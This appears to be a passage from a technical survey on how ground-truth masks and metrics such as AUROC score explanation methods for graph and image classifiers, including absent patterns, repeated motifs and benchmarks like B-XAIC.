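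Under a rule of alternatives, a copy of any pattern on a list counts. In the halogen task of Proszewska and colleagues, a molecule is positive if it contains fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine, and about 56% of the 50,000 molecules do. Another of their tasks uses a list of 480 substructures that tend to cause false positives in drug screening.

A conjunction requires two patterns together, so q is the number of them present and t is 2. A positive GridHouse graph has both a grid and a house, while a negative one has exactly one of them. In Fluoride-Carbonyl, a dataset of 8,671 molecules, a positive molecule must have both a fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen).

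Under a strength or length rule, q might be the height of a pulse in a time series. The ring-size task of Proszewska and colleagues uses a length rule, because the class depends on whether a molecule has a ring of more than six atoms.

A number rule counts copies with a threshold above 1. In the ring-counting task from the same benchmark, the positive class is "more than four rings". Stars, by Longa and colleagues, uses two thresholds to make three classes: graphs with one star, with two, and with three or four. (A star is a central node with links to several others.)

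| Rule | Benchmark | Positive class contains | Other classes contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | BA2grid | a grid | no grid |
| Presence | Benzene | a benzene ring | no benzene ring |
| Alternatives | Halogens | at least one of four elements | none of them |
| Conjunction | GridHouse | a grid and a house | a grid or a house |
| Conjunction | Fluoride-Carbonyl | both groups | one group or neither |
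| Length | Ring size | a ring of more than six atoms | smaller rings or none |
| Number | Ring counting | five or more rings | zero to four rings |
| Number | Stars | three or four stars | one star, or two |

Fontanesi and colleagues define the motif that a mask records as one "whose presence determines the prediction". This definition fits the first three rows well, but in the other rows a negative input can contain part of what the rule requires.

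### Marked rings in negative molecules

Ring counting illustrates the choice this creates. Proszewska and colleagues report that 30.12% of the molecules are positive and only 1.34% are null instances. The remaining 68.54% are therefore negative but not null. The researchers don't say how these molecules are marked, and in their captions they mention marks only for positive ones. Probably, the null instances are the molecules with no rings, and every other molecule has its rings marked, whatever its class.

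The ring-size task uses the same 50,000 molecules but treats all of its negatives, 94.32% of the data, as null. If only 1.34% of the molecules have no rings, nearly all of these negatives must contain small ones. A six-atom ring in such a molecule is therefore marked in the ring-count task but not in this one. The difference makes sense because each ring brings the total closer to five, whereas a six-atom ring does nothing to produce a seven-atom ring.

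However, marks in the negative class need a specified target class. In the version of the toy data where strips with three or more As belong to "many" and the rest to "few", suppose a classifier gives "many" a score of n/5 and "few" a score of 1 − n/5, where n is the number of As. On a strip with one A, removing that A raises the "few" score from 0.8 to 1, so its deletion effect is −0.2. Every other cell has an effect of 0. The marked cell ranks last, so a perfect explanation of the predicted class, "few", gets an AUROC of 0. With "many" as the target, the same cell has an effect of +0.2 and the AUROC is 1. The rings of a three-ring molecule are likewise evidence against its own class.

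As with BA-Neg, a network could succeed by counting, because the number of rings in a connected molecule is the number of bonds minus the number of atoms, plus one. A network that adds up contributions from all atoms can compute this by taking half of each atom's number of bonds and subtracting one. An atom with two bonds then contributes 0 whether it is in a ring or a chain, so a faithful attribution would not distinguish ring atoms from chain atoms when both have two bonds.

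The results of Proszewska and colleagues suggest that one of their networks used such a shortcut. Their graph isomorphism network, which sums over each atom's neighbours and can therefore count bonds, had a macro-F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of 99.5% on ring counting. On ring size, where counting bonds and atoms is not enough, it scored only 70.0%. Two networks that take weighted averages instead of sums scored about 83% and 80% on ring counting. If the graph isomorphism network did use this shortcut, the masks are data-true but not model-true.

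### When one copy is enough

The problem of copies arises even under the simplest presence rule. Let the pattern be a single A, and consider this strip:

`· A · · · · A · · ·`

Either A alone makes the strip positive. A classifier that follows the rule exactly works like the earlier "at least one" classifier, so every deletion effect is 0, while the Shapley values are 1/2 for each A and 0 for each blank.

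The builder could mark both As, or could accept either one as a complete answer and use the mask that gives the better score. The resulting AUROCs are:

| Attribution | Both As marked | Better of two one-A masks | Best of all three masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion effects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All credit to cell 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Random scores, on average | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

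When the mask marks both As, an explainer that finds only cell 2 gets full credit for that cell and half credit for cell 7, which ties with the eight blanks. Its average score is 0.75. With the one-A masks, the same explainer gets a perfect score, and the Shapley values score slightly lower because the A outside the mask ties with the one inside it.

Benchmarks differ in how they handle a pattern that appears more than once. Proszewska and colleagues label the atoms of each detected pattern, so their mask holds every copy. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* treats each benzene ring as a valid explanation and keeps the best match, measured by the Jaccard index. This index is the number of parts that the explanation and the mask share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. It penalises an explainer for finding more of the pattern, since an explanation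 with a single complete ring scores 1 and one with two complete, separate rings scores 6/12, or 0.5.

A mask that includes every copy suits explainers that divide credit among all contributing parts. It also suits a classifier whose score rises with each copy, because each copy then has a positive deletion effect. Accepting a single copy better suits explainers that search for a small part of the input sufficient for the prediction. The fairest general rule is to accept any set of complete copies, as in the last column. Random scores must go through the same procedure, because choosing the best of several masks raises their average to 0.70.

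No choice of mask helps deletion effects here. A researcher who uses them can remove all copies together or test only on inputs with one copy. The halogen task has plenty of such inputs because the median positive molecule has one halogen atom, although the mean is 1.8 and the maximum is 20. Shapley values do well on this task, as expected from the toy example. On 100 small molecules, Proszewska and colleagues computed the exact Shapley values of a trained network and found an average AUROC of 1.00 against the halogen masks, with a minimum of 0.91.

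A pattern that the builder regards as a single object can also contain copies of a smaller pattern that is enough to identify the class. Longa and colleagues point out that a square of four nodes is enough to identify a positive BA2grid graph, because the backgrounds contain no squares. A 3 × 3 grid contains four squares that all share the centre node. For a classifier that detects any square, removing the centre destroys all four, but removing any other node leaves at least two. Only the centre therefore has a non-zero deletion effect, and scoring nodes by that effect gives an AUROC of 5/9, or 0.56, against the nine-node mask.

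A classifier can separate the classes by looking for any loop, which is simpler than looking for a square. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (2024), report that graphs without a grid average between 1.87 and 1.93 links per node. These are the values for trees of 15 and 30 nodes, and trees have no loops. Deleting any single node from the grid still leaves a loop, and even deleting the centre leaves a ring of eight nodes, so all deletion effects are zero for this classifier.

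Some explainers still recover the whole grid. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda tested three networks on BA2grid. With one of them, class activation mapping reached an AUROC of 1.000 and integrated gradients reached 0.904. GNNExplainer scored 0.564, not much better than the random control at 0.495. All three networks classified every graph correctly, so accuracy alone does not explain these gaps.

### Copies under a number rule

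With a number rule, an explainer's score can depend on how far the input is above the threshold. In the "three or more As" data, each A in a strip with exactly three is necessary. Removing one changes the class, so deletion effects give an AUROC of 1. In a strip with four As, no single A is necessary, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. The Shapley value of each A is 1/3 in the first strip and 1/4 in the second, so both sets of values distinguish the As from the rest of the strip.

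The same calculation for Stars, with each graph's own class as the target, gives an uneven result. Assume that the classifier counts stars exactly and puts a graph with no stars in the one-star class:

| Stars in the graph | Class | Class after removing one star | Deletion effect of a star | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | one | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | two | one | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | three or four | two | 1 | 1 |
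| 4 | three or four | three or four | 0 | 0.5 |

Longa and colleagues found a similar order in the AUROCs they obtained from trained networks. They describe the scores as quite high for two stars and limited for the other two classes, and no combination of network and explainer exceeded 0.8 on graphs with one star. The match is suggestive, but their networks did not count stars exactly. When Longa and colleagues removed the backgrounds, leaving only the stars, every network predicted "three or four", even for a single star. The networks evidently also used the background, which the masks leave out.

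### Half of a conjunction

The positive class of a conjunction is easy to mark. A positive GridHouse graph needs both its grid and its house, so both belong in the mask, and deletion effects and Shapley values both show that each matters. The negative class is harder to mark. If a graph has a grid but no house, its class might be explained by the grid, by the missing house, or by nothing in particular.

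A person would probably mention the missing house, because adding one would change the class. But an attribution can only score parts that the input contains. That leaves the grid or nothing, and the data do not determine which is right. Let g be 1 if a graph has an intact grid and 0 otherwise, and define h in the same way for the house. Three different formulas for the negative-class score agree on every graph in the data set:

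| Negative-class score | Grid only | House only | Both | Neither (not in the data) | Deletion effect of a grid node | AUROC if the grid is marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − gh | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 − g − h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| g + h − 2gh | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

The last two columns refer to a graph with only a grid. The top-row classifier checks whether both motifs are present, and the grid makes no difference to its output. The middle-row classifier counts missing motifs, so the grid is evidence against the negative class. The bottom-row classifier tests for exactly one motif, so the grid is the correct explanation. A perfect attribution can score 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on which classifier the network has learned.

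The builder can improve the benchmark by adding graphs with neither motif to the negative class. This rules out the bottom row, and an accurate classifier can no longer need the grid to predict the negative class. The builder should then leave the grid out of the negative mask. Fluoride-Carbonyl allows negatives with neither group, although *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* doesn't specify how a molecule with only one of them is marked.

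Longa and colleagues found signs of this problem in trained networks. They compared AUROC with a measure of fidelity, which is high if the network keeps its prediction when given only the highlighted part and loses it when that part is missing. In the positive class, combinations of network and explainer with a higher AUROC also tended to have higher fidelity. In the negative class the relationship reversed, with one partial exception. The explanations with high AUROC highlighted the grid or the house, while those with high fidelity included parts of the random background.

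If the network checks for both motifs, a correctly marked grid should have low fidelity. Removing the grid doesn't change the negative prediction, so its fidelity score is zero. No other explanation could score higher for such a network, because removing parts never creates the missing motif. The high-fidelity explanations therefore suggest that some networks also responded to the background. Longa and colleagues attribute the difference between the classes to "laziness", their name for the one-detector problem. They conclude that explanations for the default class are unreliable, but the table shows that the problem may be the mask instead.

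Copies and conjunctions can occur together. For example, a molecule might have three fluorine atoms and one carbonyl group, with the group counted as a single part. Removing the carbonyl group makes the molecule negative, but removing one fluorine does not, so deletion effects give all the credit to the carbonyl group. Their AUROC against a mask of all four parts is (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4, or 0.625. The Shapley value is 3/4 for the carbonyl group and 1/12 for each fluorine, so all four parts rank above the rest of the molecule. The carbonyl group should get more credit because it has no substitute, but a binary mask cannot represent that difference.

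### Locating a cause and separating classes

The scheme works best when each positive example contains one clear copy of the pattern. The builder then knows that the pattern causes the label and where the pattern is, and AUROC measures how well an explainer finds it. Khasanova and Tetko (2026) used this kind of test to find out whether disagreements between explainers come from the explainers or from inaccurate models. They labelled molecules by whether they contained functional groups (small groups of atoms with characteristic chemical behaviour) and trained a highly accurate model. All the explainers they tested highlighted the correct atoms.

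Proszewska and colleagues had less success with a wider range of patterns. For their most accurate network, average AUROC over seven tasks ranged from 0.60 to 0.87, depending on the explainer. Single atoms were the easiest to find and rings the hardest. An accurate model therefore does not guarantee good localisation, although the comparison is imperfect because the masks for ring counting may not describe what the network computes.

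A deciding-pattern scheme cannot test whether an explainer separates the evidence for rival classes. Under the "contains an A" rule, an explainer that highlights every A in a strip gets an AUROC of 1 on every positive strip, even though it ignores both the classifier and the target class. In a per-class scheme, a strip with both AA and BB would expose this explainer, because the correct cells change with the target. Under the "contains an A" rule, the "no A" class has no cells of its own, so switching the target only reverses the signs of the correct scores.

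Adding alternative patterns or a second required pattern doesn't help, because all the patterns support the same class. Using the number of patterns to decide between more classes doesn't help either, because the explainer has to find the same nodes whichever class is the target. In a Stars graph with two stars, for example, both stars count in favour of "two" over "one" when "two" is the target, and both count against "one" when "one" is the target.

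## What the correct explanation is when the pattern is absent

Under the rule "contains an A", a blank strip belongs to the negative class:

`· · · · · · · · · ·`

The correct explanation is that there is no A, but an attribution can only score the ten blank cells. The literature contains five ways to deal with this.

| Answer | On the blank strip |
|---|---|
| There is nothing to score | leave the strip out |
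| All parts matter equally | ten equal scores |
| The explanation is the region where the pattern could have been | mark cells 1 to 10 |
| The explanation is what would change the class if it were there | an A in any one cell |
| Absence shows only when the pattern is present | take a strip with an A and explain its score for "absent" |

### Leaving the input out

Most benchmark builders score explanations only on inputs that contain the pattern. Proszewska and colleagues compare their benchmark, B-XAIC, with six other graph benchmarks, none of which evaluates explanations on null instances. The argument for leaving these out is that if no part of the input is the reason for the class, no list of scores over the parts is correct, and AUROC is undefined anyway.

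If explanations are scored only on inputs that contain the pattern, nobody checks what the explainer does on the other inputs, which can be most of the data. In one B-XAIC task, the classifier predicts whether a molecule contains boron, and 97.77% of the molecules do not. An explainer that picks out the boron atom when there is one, and a random atom when there isn't, would get a perfect score even though it misleads the user on nearly every molecule.

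Filtering explanations before scoring can have a similar effect. Longa and colleagues discard every explanation whose largest and smallest scores differ by less than 0.001, because they consider it uninformative, and then rescale the rest to the range 0 to 1. But on a null instance, equal scores may be the correct explanation. If an explainer returns equal scores on 90 null graphs and a false peak on ten, the filter keeps only the ten mistakes, and rescaling makes a tiny peak look the same as a large one.

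### When equal scores are correct

Proszewska and colleagues hold that all parts of the input matter equally when the pattern is absent. In their view, if a molecule has no boron, no atom has more to do with that absence than any other. One can use Shapley values to determine when this is true.

Suppose that each cell of a strip holds an A with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and that the classifier outputs 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". To compute Shapley values for the blank strip, let v(S) be the average output when the cells in S are blank and the other cells are random. The output is 0 only if all the random cells also turn out blank, so

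$$v(S) = 1 - 0.95^{\,10-|S|}$$

where |S| is the number of cells in S. With no cells fixed, the average output is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.401. With all ten fixed it is 0. The Shapley values therefore add up to −0.401. Since v(S) depends only on how many cells are in S and not on which ones, all ten cells get the same value, about −0.040. (The first cell to be fixed lowers the output by 0.032 and the last by 0.05, and 0.040 is the average over all positions in the order.) The values are negative because the target class is "present". For "absent" they are +0.040.

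Equal scores are correct here only because the cells are interchangeable. If cell 1 holds an A with probability 0.2 and each of the others with probability 0.05, the Shapley value is −0.161 for cell 1 and −0.037 for each of the others. A blank in cell 1 is stronger evidence of absence because an A was more likely to be there.

The pattern can also give the cells unequal attributions. Suppose the rule is "contains AA" and the probability is back at 0.05 everywhere. Each pair of neighbouring cells holds AA with probability 0.0025, and a blank in either cell prevents this, so the two cells split the credit equally. Cells 1 and 10 each belong to one pair, while the others belong to two. Ignoring the small overlap between pairs, the end cells get about −0.00125 and the inner cells about −0.0025.

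If the comparison input is also blank, v(S) is 0 for every S, so all the Shapley values are zero whatever the pattern or the probabilities. The same happens in an exact version of the B-XAIC tasks, in which Proszewska and colleagues apply the class rule directly to a molecule with some of its atoms deleted. Deleting atoms never creates a boron atom, so every atom in a molecule without boron gets a value of zero.

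Real molecules are more like the strip with unequal probabilities. Halogen atoms usually form a single bond, so a halogen could easily replace a carbon at the end of a chain, but not a carbon bonded to four other atoms. If the comparison uses realistic molecules, the chain ends should get more credit for the absence of halogens. Equal scores are right when the comparison molecule has no halogens either, but then every score is zero.

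### The region where the pattern could have been

A builder can mark all the places that the classifier had to check, instead of giving every part the same score. The Infection data set, which Longa and colleagues adapted from earlier work, does this. It is a random graph with one-way links and 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. The classifier sorts the nodes into three classes: infected, one or two links downstream of an infected node, or farther away.

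For a node in the middle class, any path of one or two links from an infected node counts as a valid explanation, and Longa and colleagues keep the one that gives the best score. For a node in the last class, they mark every path of up to two links that leads to it, reasoning that the network has to check all the nodes on these paths to rule out a nearby infection.

Marking the whole region where the pattern could occur gives null instances a non-empty mask, so AUROC can be computed again, but it tests very little. Each node has about four incoming links on average, so the region typically contains around 20 other nodes, and the remaining 980 or so are unmarked. A typical two-layer network computes a node's class from this region alone, so any explainer that gives positive scores inside it and zero outside gets an AUROC of 1, even if it gives nearly all the attribution to one arbitrary neighbour.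 If the pattern can occur anywhere, the region is the entire input, so nothing is unmarked and AUROC is undefined again.

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) consider a classifier that labels brain scans "tumor" or "no tumor". They define an explanation as a smallest set of pixel values that is both sufficient and necessary for the output. Sufficiency means that if these pixels are fixed, the output stays the same with high probability as the rest of the scan varies. Necessity means that, usually, at least one of these pixels belongs to a minimal set of pixels whose values would have to change for the output to change. Both probabilities are relative to a chosen set of possible scans.

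A tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, so Chockler and Halpern regard all pixels as equally important for "no tumor". They point out that existing tools that build an explanation by working down a ranking of pixels don't work in this case. An explanation can still leave out some pixels. If tumours have a known minimum size, a grid of pixels spaced more closely than that size is enough to rule one out.

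The strip also has nets. Under the "contains AA" rule, blanks in cells 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 guarantee that the pair is absent, whatever the other cells hold. No set of four cells can do this, but five other sets of five can. If the pattern is AAA, cells 3, 6 and 9 are enough. The net needs all ten cells only when the pattern is a single A. A benchmark that marked only one net for AA would penalise an explainer for finding another, so it should accept any of the six. Marking only one net would also penalise the correct Shapley values, which are about the same for all the inner cells.

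Chockler and Halpern also discuss how a radiologist would probably answer, which is by pointing to the most suspicious regions and explaining why they do not show a tumour. Their definition can produce this kind of answer if the possible scans are limited to those in which the unsuspicious regions are blank, or if the sufficiency condition requires a lower probability.

This flexibility causes trouble when the pattern is rare. Brain tumours are so rare that "no tumor" is almost certain whatever a single pixel shows, so any single pixel can pass as an explanation. In the strip example, if each cell holds an A with probability 0.001, a random strip has no A 99% of the time, so a 99% sufficiency requirement is met without fixing any cells. If the probability is 0.05, meeting the same requirement means fixing all ten blank cells, while a 90% requirement takes eight. Chockler and Halpern suggest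 using scans from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour and requiring probabilities very close to 1. A benchmark builder who follows them would have to publish the comparison inputs along with the masks, because the correct explanation depends on those inputs.

### What would have to be added

Another answer is to describe what is missing. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) borrow the term "pertinent negative" from medicine for a factor whose absence is necessary for a conclusion. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. The absence of sputum and chills points to flu, so these two symptoms are pertinent negatives. In one of their image examples, a network recognises a handwritten 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the digit into a 5.

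Their method looks for a small addition δ to the input x that changes the predicted class t:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\max\Big\{s_t(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq t}s_i(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

Here s_i is the network's score for class i. The first term rewards additions that put another class ahead of t, up to a margin of κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to a few pixels. The last uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to reproduce ordinary images, to penalise additions that look unrealistic. The constants c, β and γ weight the terms. The search may only add to the input.

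A pertinent negative is something whose absence from the input supports the class, whereas a part with a negative score is present in the input. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that someone who asks why an input belongs to a class mainly wants supporting evidence.

On the blank strip, the pertinent negative is an A in any one of the ten cells. All ten are equally good, so the method would choose one more or less arbitrarily. A benchmark could accept any addition that completes the pattern, but it would then be testing a search for input changes rather than an attribution. What counts as an addition also depends on the background. In images of digits the background is black, so any lighter pixel is an addition. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as the background. But later critics have pointed out that black or common colours can mean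 something in a photograph, and it is then unclear whether the network relies on the black pixels or on the absence of something else.

A missing pattern is easier to score if the pattern has a fixed place. *Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs* (Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2022) deals with graphs in which each node always represents the same thing, such as a region of the brain. A motif is then a set of links between specific nodes, so it is well defined even in a graph that lacks it. The paper's explainer, GraphSHAP, computes Shapley values for motifs instead of single links. Its "toggle" version tests a motif by removing the motif's links that are in the graph and adding those that are not. A motif that is missing entirely can therefore get its own score.

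To test this, Perotti and colleagues generated 500 graphs of 100 nodes and chose six motifs of ten links each. They added motifs to some graphs of one class and deleted them from some graphs of the other, at a different frequency for each motif, so a motif's absence was real evidence about the class. They expected larger scores for motifs with higher frequencies, and a negative sign where the motif's presence or absence pointed to class 0. The toggle scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with these expectations. GNNExplainer and SubgraphX, an explainer that searches for an important connected subgraph, could not assign importance to missing links.

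Toggling works less well for a motif that is partly present. If a graph has two of the motif's ten links, toggling removes those two and adds the other eight, so the classifier never receives the complete motif.

Perotti and colleagues also applied GraphSHAP to brain networks from 871 people, 403 of them with autism. For one patient, the absence of a single motif accounted for most of the explanation of an autism diagnosis. This shows that an explanation can attribute a classification to a missing pattern. The case is weak evidence about autism, however, because the motif's score was only about 0.02 on a probability scale and the classifier's accuracy was only 0.685.

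### Explaining "absent" on an input that has the pattern

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, start from the network instead of the input. They say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. If f(x, 1) is the activation with the concept present and f(x, 0) the activation without it, the condition is

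$$f(x,1) < f(x,0)$$

The neuron may be one of the network's outputs, such as the score for "absent". An attribution for this output on a blank strip cannot show the role of the A. Hesse and colleagues therefore explain the "absent" score on an input from another class, one that contains the concept. They call this a non-target attribution. The concept should get a negative attribution score.

For example, take this strip:

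`· · · A · · · · · ·`

A classifier that follows the rule gives this strip an "absent" score of 0, and removing the A raises the score to 1. Cell 4 therefore has a deletion effect of −1, and the other cells have effects of 0. Reversing the signs gives an AUROC of 1 against the ordinary mask, so a benchmark can test this kind of explanation without any new marks. But this strip contains the A, so the test doesn't show what the explainer would return on the blank one. And if the classifier's two outputs always add up to 1, switching the target only reverses the signs, so the test adds nothing to the usual one.

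Hesse and colleagues trained a small network, with a separate output for each class, to tell images with one green pixel from images without one. Every image also had 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels, which carried no information about the class. The network learned a "no green" output that the other coloured pixels raise and a green pixel lowers. Integrated gradients highlights the other coloured pixels on an image without green, and on an image with a green pixel it gives that pixel a negative score for "no green".

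The first result explains the network correctly, although, as Hesse and colleagues point out, it fails to reveal the role of green in the rule. The network has no constant terms, so an entirely black image gets a score of 0, and any positive score for "no green" has to come from the coloured pixels. An explanation of green's absence that is true to the model is therefore far from equal across pixels, even though the green pixel could have been anywhere.

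Absences also matter in larger networks. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case had a colourful patch and no malignant case did. A standard remedy is to penalise the network during training when the patch contributes to the "benign" score. A network trained with this penalty still classified only 17% of malignant cases correctly when the researchers added patches to them, which suggests that it was using the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising the patch's effect on the "malignant" score as well raised this to 43%. The network trained with both penalties classified 88% of malignant cases correctly when they had no patches, so much of the bias remained.

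Attributions are noisy, so a negative score alone does not prove that the network encodes an absence. Hesse and colleagues therefore also pasted patches into images and measured the change in activation. In VGG19, an image classifier, pasting in the patches that activated each channel least lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches lowered it to 2.68. A benchmark builder can run a cleaner version of this check by adding the pattern to a null instance and leaving everything else unchanged.

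### How B-XAIC scores null instances

B-XAIC is the most developed attempt to score null instances directly. Proszewska and colleagues drew its 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of 2.5 million drug-like compounds, and favoured the rarer classes in the draw. An average molecule has about 35 atoms. There are seven yes-or-no tasks, with separate masks for atoms and, where the pattern has any, for bonds:

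| Task | Positive molecules | Null instances | Average share of atoms marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains boron | 2.23% | 97.77% | 4.1% |
| Contains phosphorus | 13.22% | 86.78% | 4.3% |
| Contains a halogen | 55.87% | 44.13% | 6.0% |
| Contains indole (two particular fused rings) | 36.81% | 63.19% | 31.3% |
| Contains a substructure linked to false positives in screening | 32.89% | 67.11% | 34.1% |
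| More than four rings | 30.12% | 1.34% | 64.0% |
| A ring of more than six atoms | 5.68% | 94.32% | 27.1% |

The last column covers only molecules that have marks. For these, Proszewska and colleagues use AUROC and call the result the subgraph score. For null instances they check whether any atom's score stands out from the rest, using the interquartile rule, a common test for outliers. Let Q₁ and Q₃ be the lower and upper quartiles of a molecule's scores. The rule sets two fences:

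$$L = Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1) \qquad U = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

The molecule gets 1 if every score lies between L and U, and 0 otherwise. The null score is the average over all null instances. Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a constant, does not change the result, so researchers do not need to put different explainers on a common scale. For the same reason, ten scores of −0.040 get 1, just as ten zeros do.

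Here is the rule applied to a molecule of nine atoms, with the scores in ascending order:

| Scores | Q₁, Q₃ | Fences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 5 | 0, 8 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 12 | 3, 5 | 0, 8 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.01 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 10 | −15, 25 | 1 |

The rule works as intended in the first two rows. In the third row the scores are almost identical, but most of them tie, so the fences are close enough together that a difference of 0.01 counts as an outlier. In the fourth row an explainer singles out four atoms for no reason and still passes. The rule detects isolated peaks, which is not quite the same as testing whether the scores are equal.

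For the graph isomorphism network, their most accurate classifier, Proszewska and colleagues report these averages over the seven tasks. The bottom row is a calculation for an explainer that gives every atom the same score:

| Explainer | Null score | Subgraph score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
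| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Constant scores | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Guided Backprop and Deconvolution are gradient methods that change how signals pass backwards through the network. PGMExplainer randomly perturbs atoms and fits a statistical model to the effects. The gradient methods are generally better at finding a pattern when it is present, but most also produce peaks when it is absent. Integrated gradients is an extreme case on the screening-substructure task, where its null score is only 0.07.

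The constant explainer averages 0.75, higher than 11 of the 14 explainers that Proszewska and colleagues tested on atoms. Random scores do about as well. If each atom gets a random number between 0 and 1, the quartiles are near 0.25 and 0.75 and the fences near −0.5 and 1.5, so hardly any molecule fails. The researchers include the average only as a summary and warn that it can hide a poor result on one of the two scores. The scores need to be read together because neither a constant nor a random explainer can do well on both.

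The null scores also depend on the factor of 1.5 in the formula. Raising it to 3 increases the null score for integrated gradients from 0.39 to 0.70. The order of the explainers changes less. Of the ten compared, PGMExplainer comes first and integrated gradients last with every factor the researchers tried.

Some high null scores may arise because the outlier rule allows large highlighted groups. An explainer that scores selected atoms 1 and all others 0 passes whenever it selects between roughly a quarter and three quarters of the molecule. This could help SubgraphX, which looks for a whole subgraph. Proszewska and colleagues also report the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 for equal scores and approaches 1 when one part has all the credit. But these coefficients are hard to reconcile with the null scores. For bonds, GNNExplainer has an average Gini coefficient of 1.000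 and a null score of 0.56, although a molecule with all the credit on one bond would always fail the outlier rule. The coefficients may describe scores pooled over many molecules.

Proszewska and colleagues describe the null score as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a reliable explainer. The fourth row of the nine-atom example supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but it is doubtful that it is necessary. On the strip where cell 1 was more likely to hold an A, the correct Shapley values were −0.161 for cell 1 and −0.037 for the other nine cells. Both quartiles are −0.037, so cell 1 is an outlier and the correct attribution gets 0. The correct explanation of the green-pixel network would also fail. An image of 1,024 pixels with 8 to 12 coloured ones has quartiles of zero, so every coloured pixel with a non-zero score counts as an outlier.

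The same may be true of the trained networks in B-XAIC. Proszewska and colleagues attribute the low null scores of gradient methods to the network's output, which remains unevenly sensitive to atoms even when none of them is relevant to the rule. If so, an explainer that reports this sensitivity accurately loses points for a property of the network. Computing the network's exact Shapley values on small null molecules and applying the outlier rule to them could help separate this effect from the explainer's own errors. If the exact values often fail too, a low null score is not good evidence against an explainer.

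## Benchmarks that mark explanations for only some classes

In a partial-coverage scheme, some classes have non-empty masks and others do not. The boron task in B-XAIC is a clear example, because a molecule without boron has no boron atom to mark. Other benchmarks leave masks empty for reasons mostly unrelated to the class rule, but the empty masks look the same in the data file.

### Three reasons for an empty mask

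Suppose a hospital builds a benchmark from chest scans in three classes: tumour, pneumonia and healthy. Only the tumour scans have outlines. The healthy scans have none because there is nothing to outline. The pneumonia scans might have none because the money ran out before anyone marked them, or because the radiologists examined every scan but were told to outline only tumours.

| Why the mask is empty | What it tells a researcher | Is a highlighted part an error? |
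|---|---|---|
| The class rule gives the class no pattern | the input has no pattern | yes |
| Nobody marked the evidence for this class | nothing | unknown |
| The instructions covered only one kind of content | the annotators found none of that content | unknown, unless the explainer presents the part as that content |

The "yes" in the top row means only that the highlighted part is not a pattern under the data set's rule. The network may still have responded to it, as the green-pixel network of Hesse and colleagues did to the other coloured pixels.

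### A strip with three classes

Let each strip contain one A, one B or neither, and let that determine its class. Any Cs are clutter. The builder has stored masks for class A only:

| Strip | Class | Stored mask | Cells that determine the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `· C · A · · · C · ·` | A | 4 | 4 |
| `· · C · · · B · · C` | B | none | 7 |
| `· C · · · · · C · ·` | neither | none | none in particular |

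Suppose that the classifier gives the right class a score of 1 and the others 0, and that an explainer reports the deletion effects for the right class without error. Cell 4 of the A strip and cell 7 of the B strip each get 1. Every cell of the third strip gets 0, because removing a C doesn't change the class. Against the stored masks, this perfect explainer gets the following results:

| Measure | A strip | B strip | "Neither" strip |
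|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| Precision-recall area | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| Relevance mass | 1 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |
| Outlier rule for null instances | does not apply | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in class score when the top cell is removed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the B strip, the explainer identifies exactly the right cell, yet both mask-based measures that return a number give it the worst possible score. The measure in the bottom row works for every class because it doesn't use the masks. But it tests the attribution against the classifier, so it cannot show whether the classifier learned the builder's rule.

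The average AUROC depends on how the researcher handles the undefined entries. If the classes are equally common, skipping these entries gives an average of 1, counting them as 0.5 gives 0.67, and counting them as 0 gives 0.33. A published average is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which method was used.

Pooling the cells of all three strips before scoring ensures that every measure is defined, but it counts the B as an error. The pool has one marked cell and 29 unmarked ones. The perfect explainer gives its top score to both the A and the B, so its pooled precision-recall area is 0.5. An explainer that finds the A and returns zeros for the B strip gets 1, although it misses the reason for one of the three predictions.

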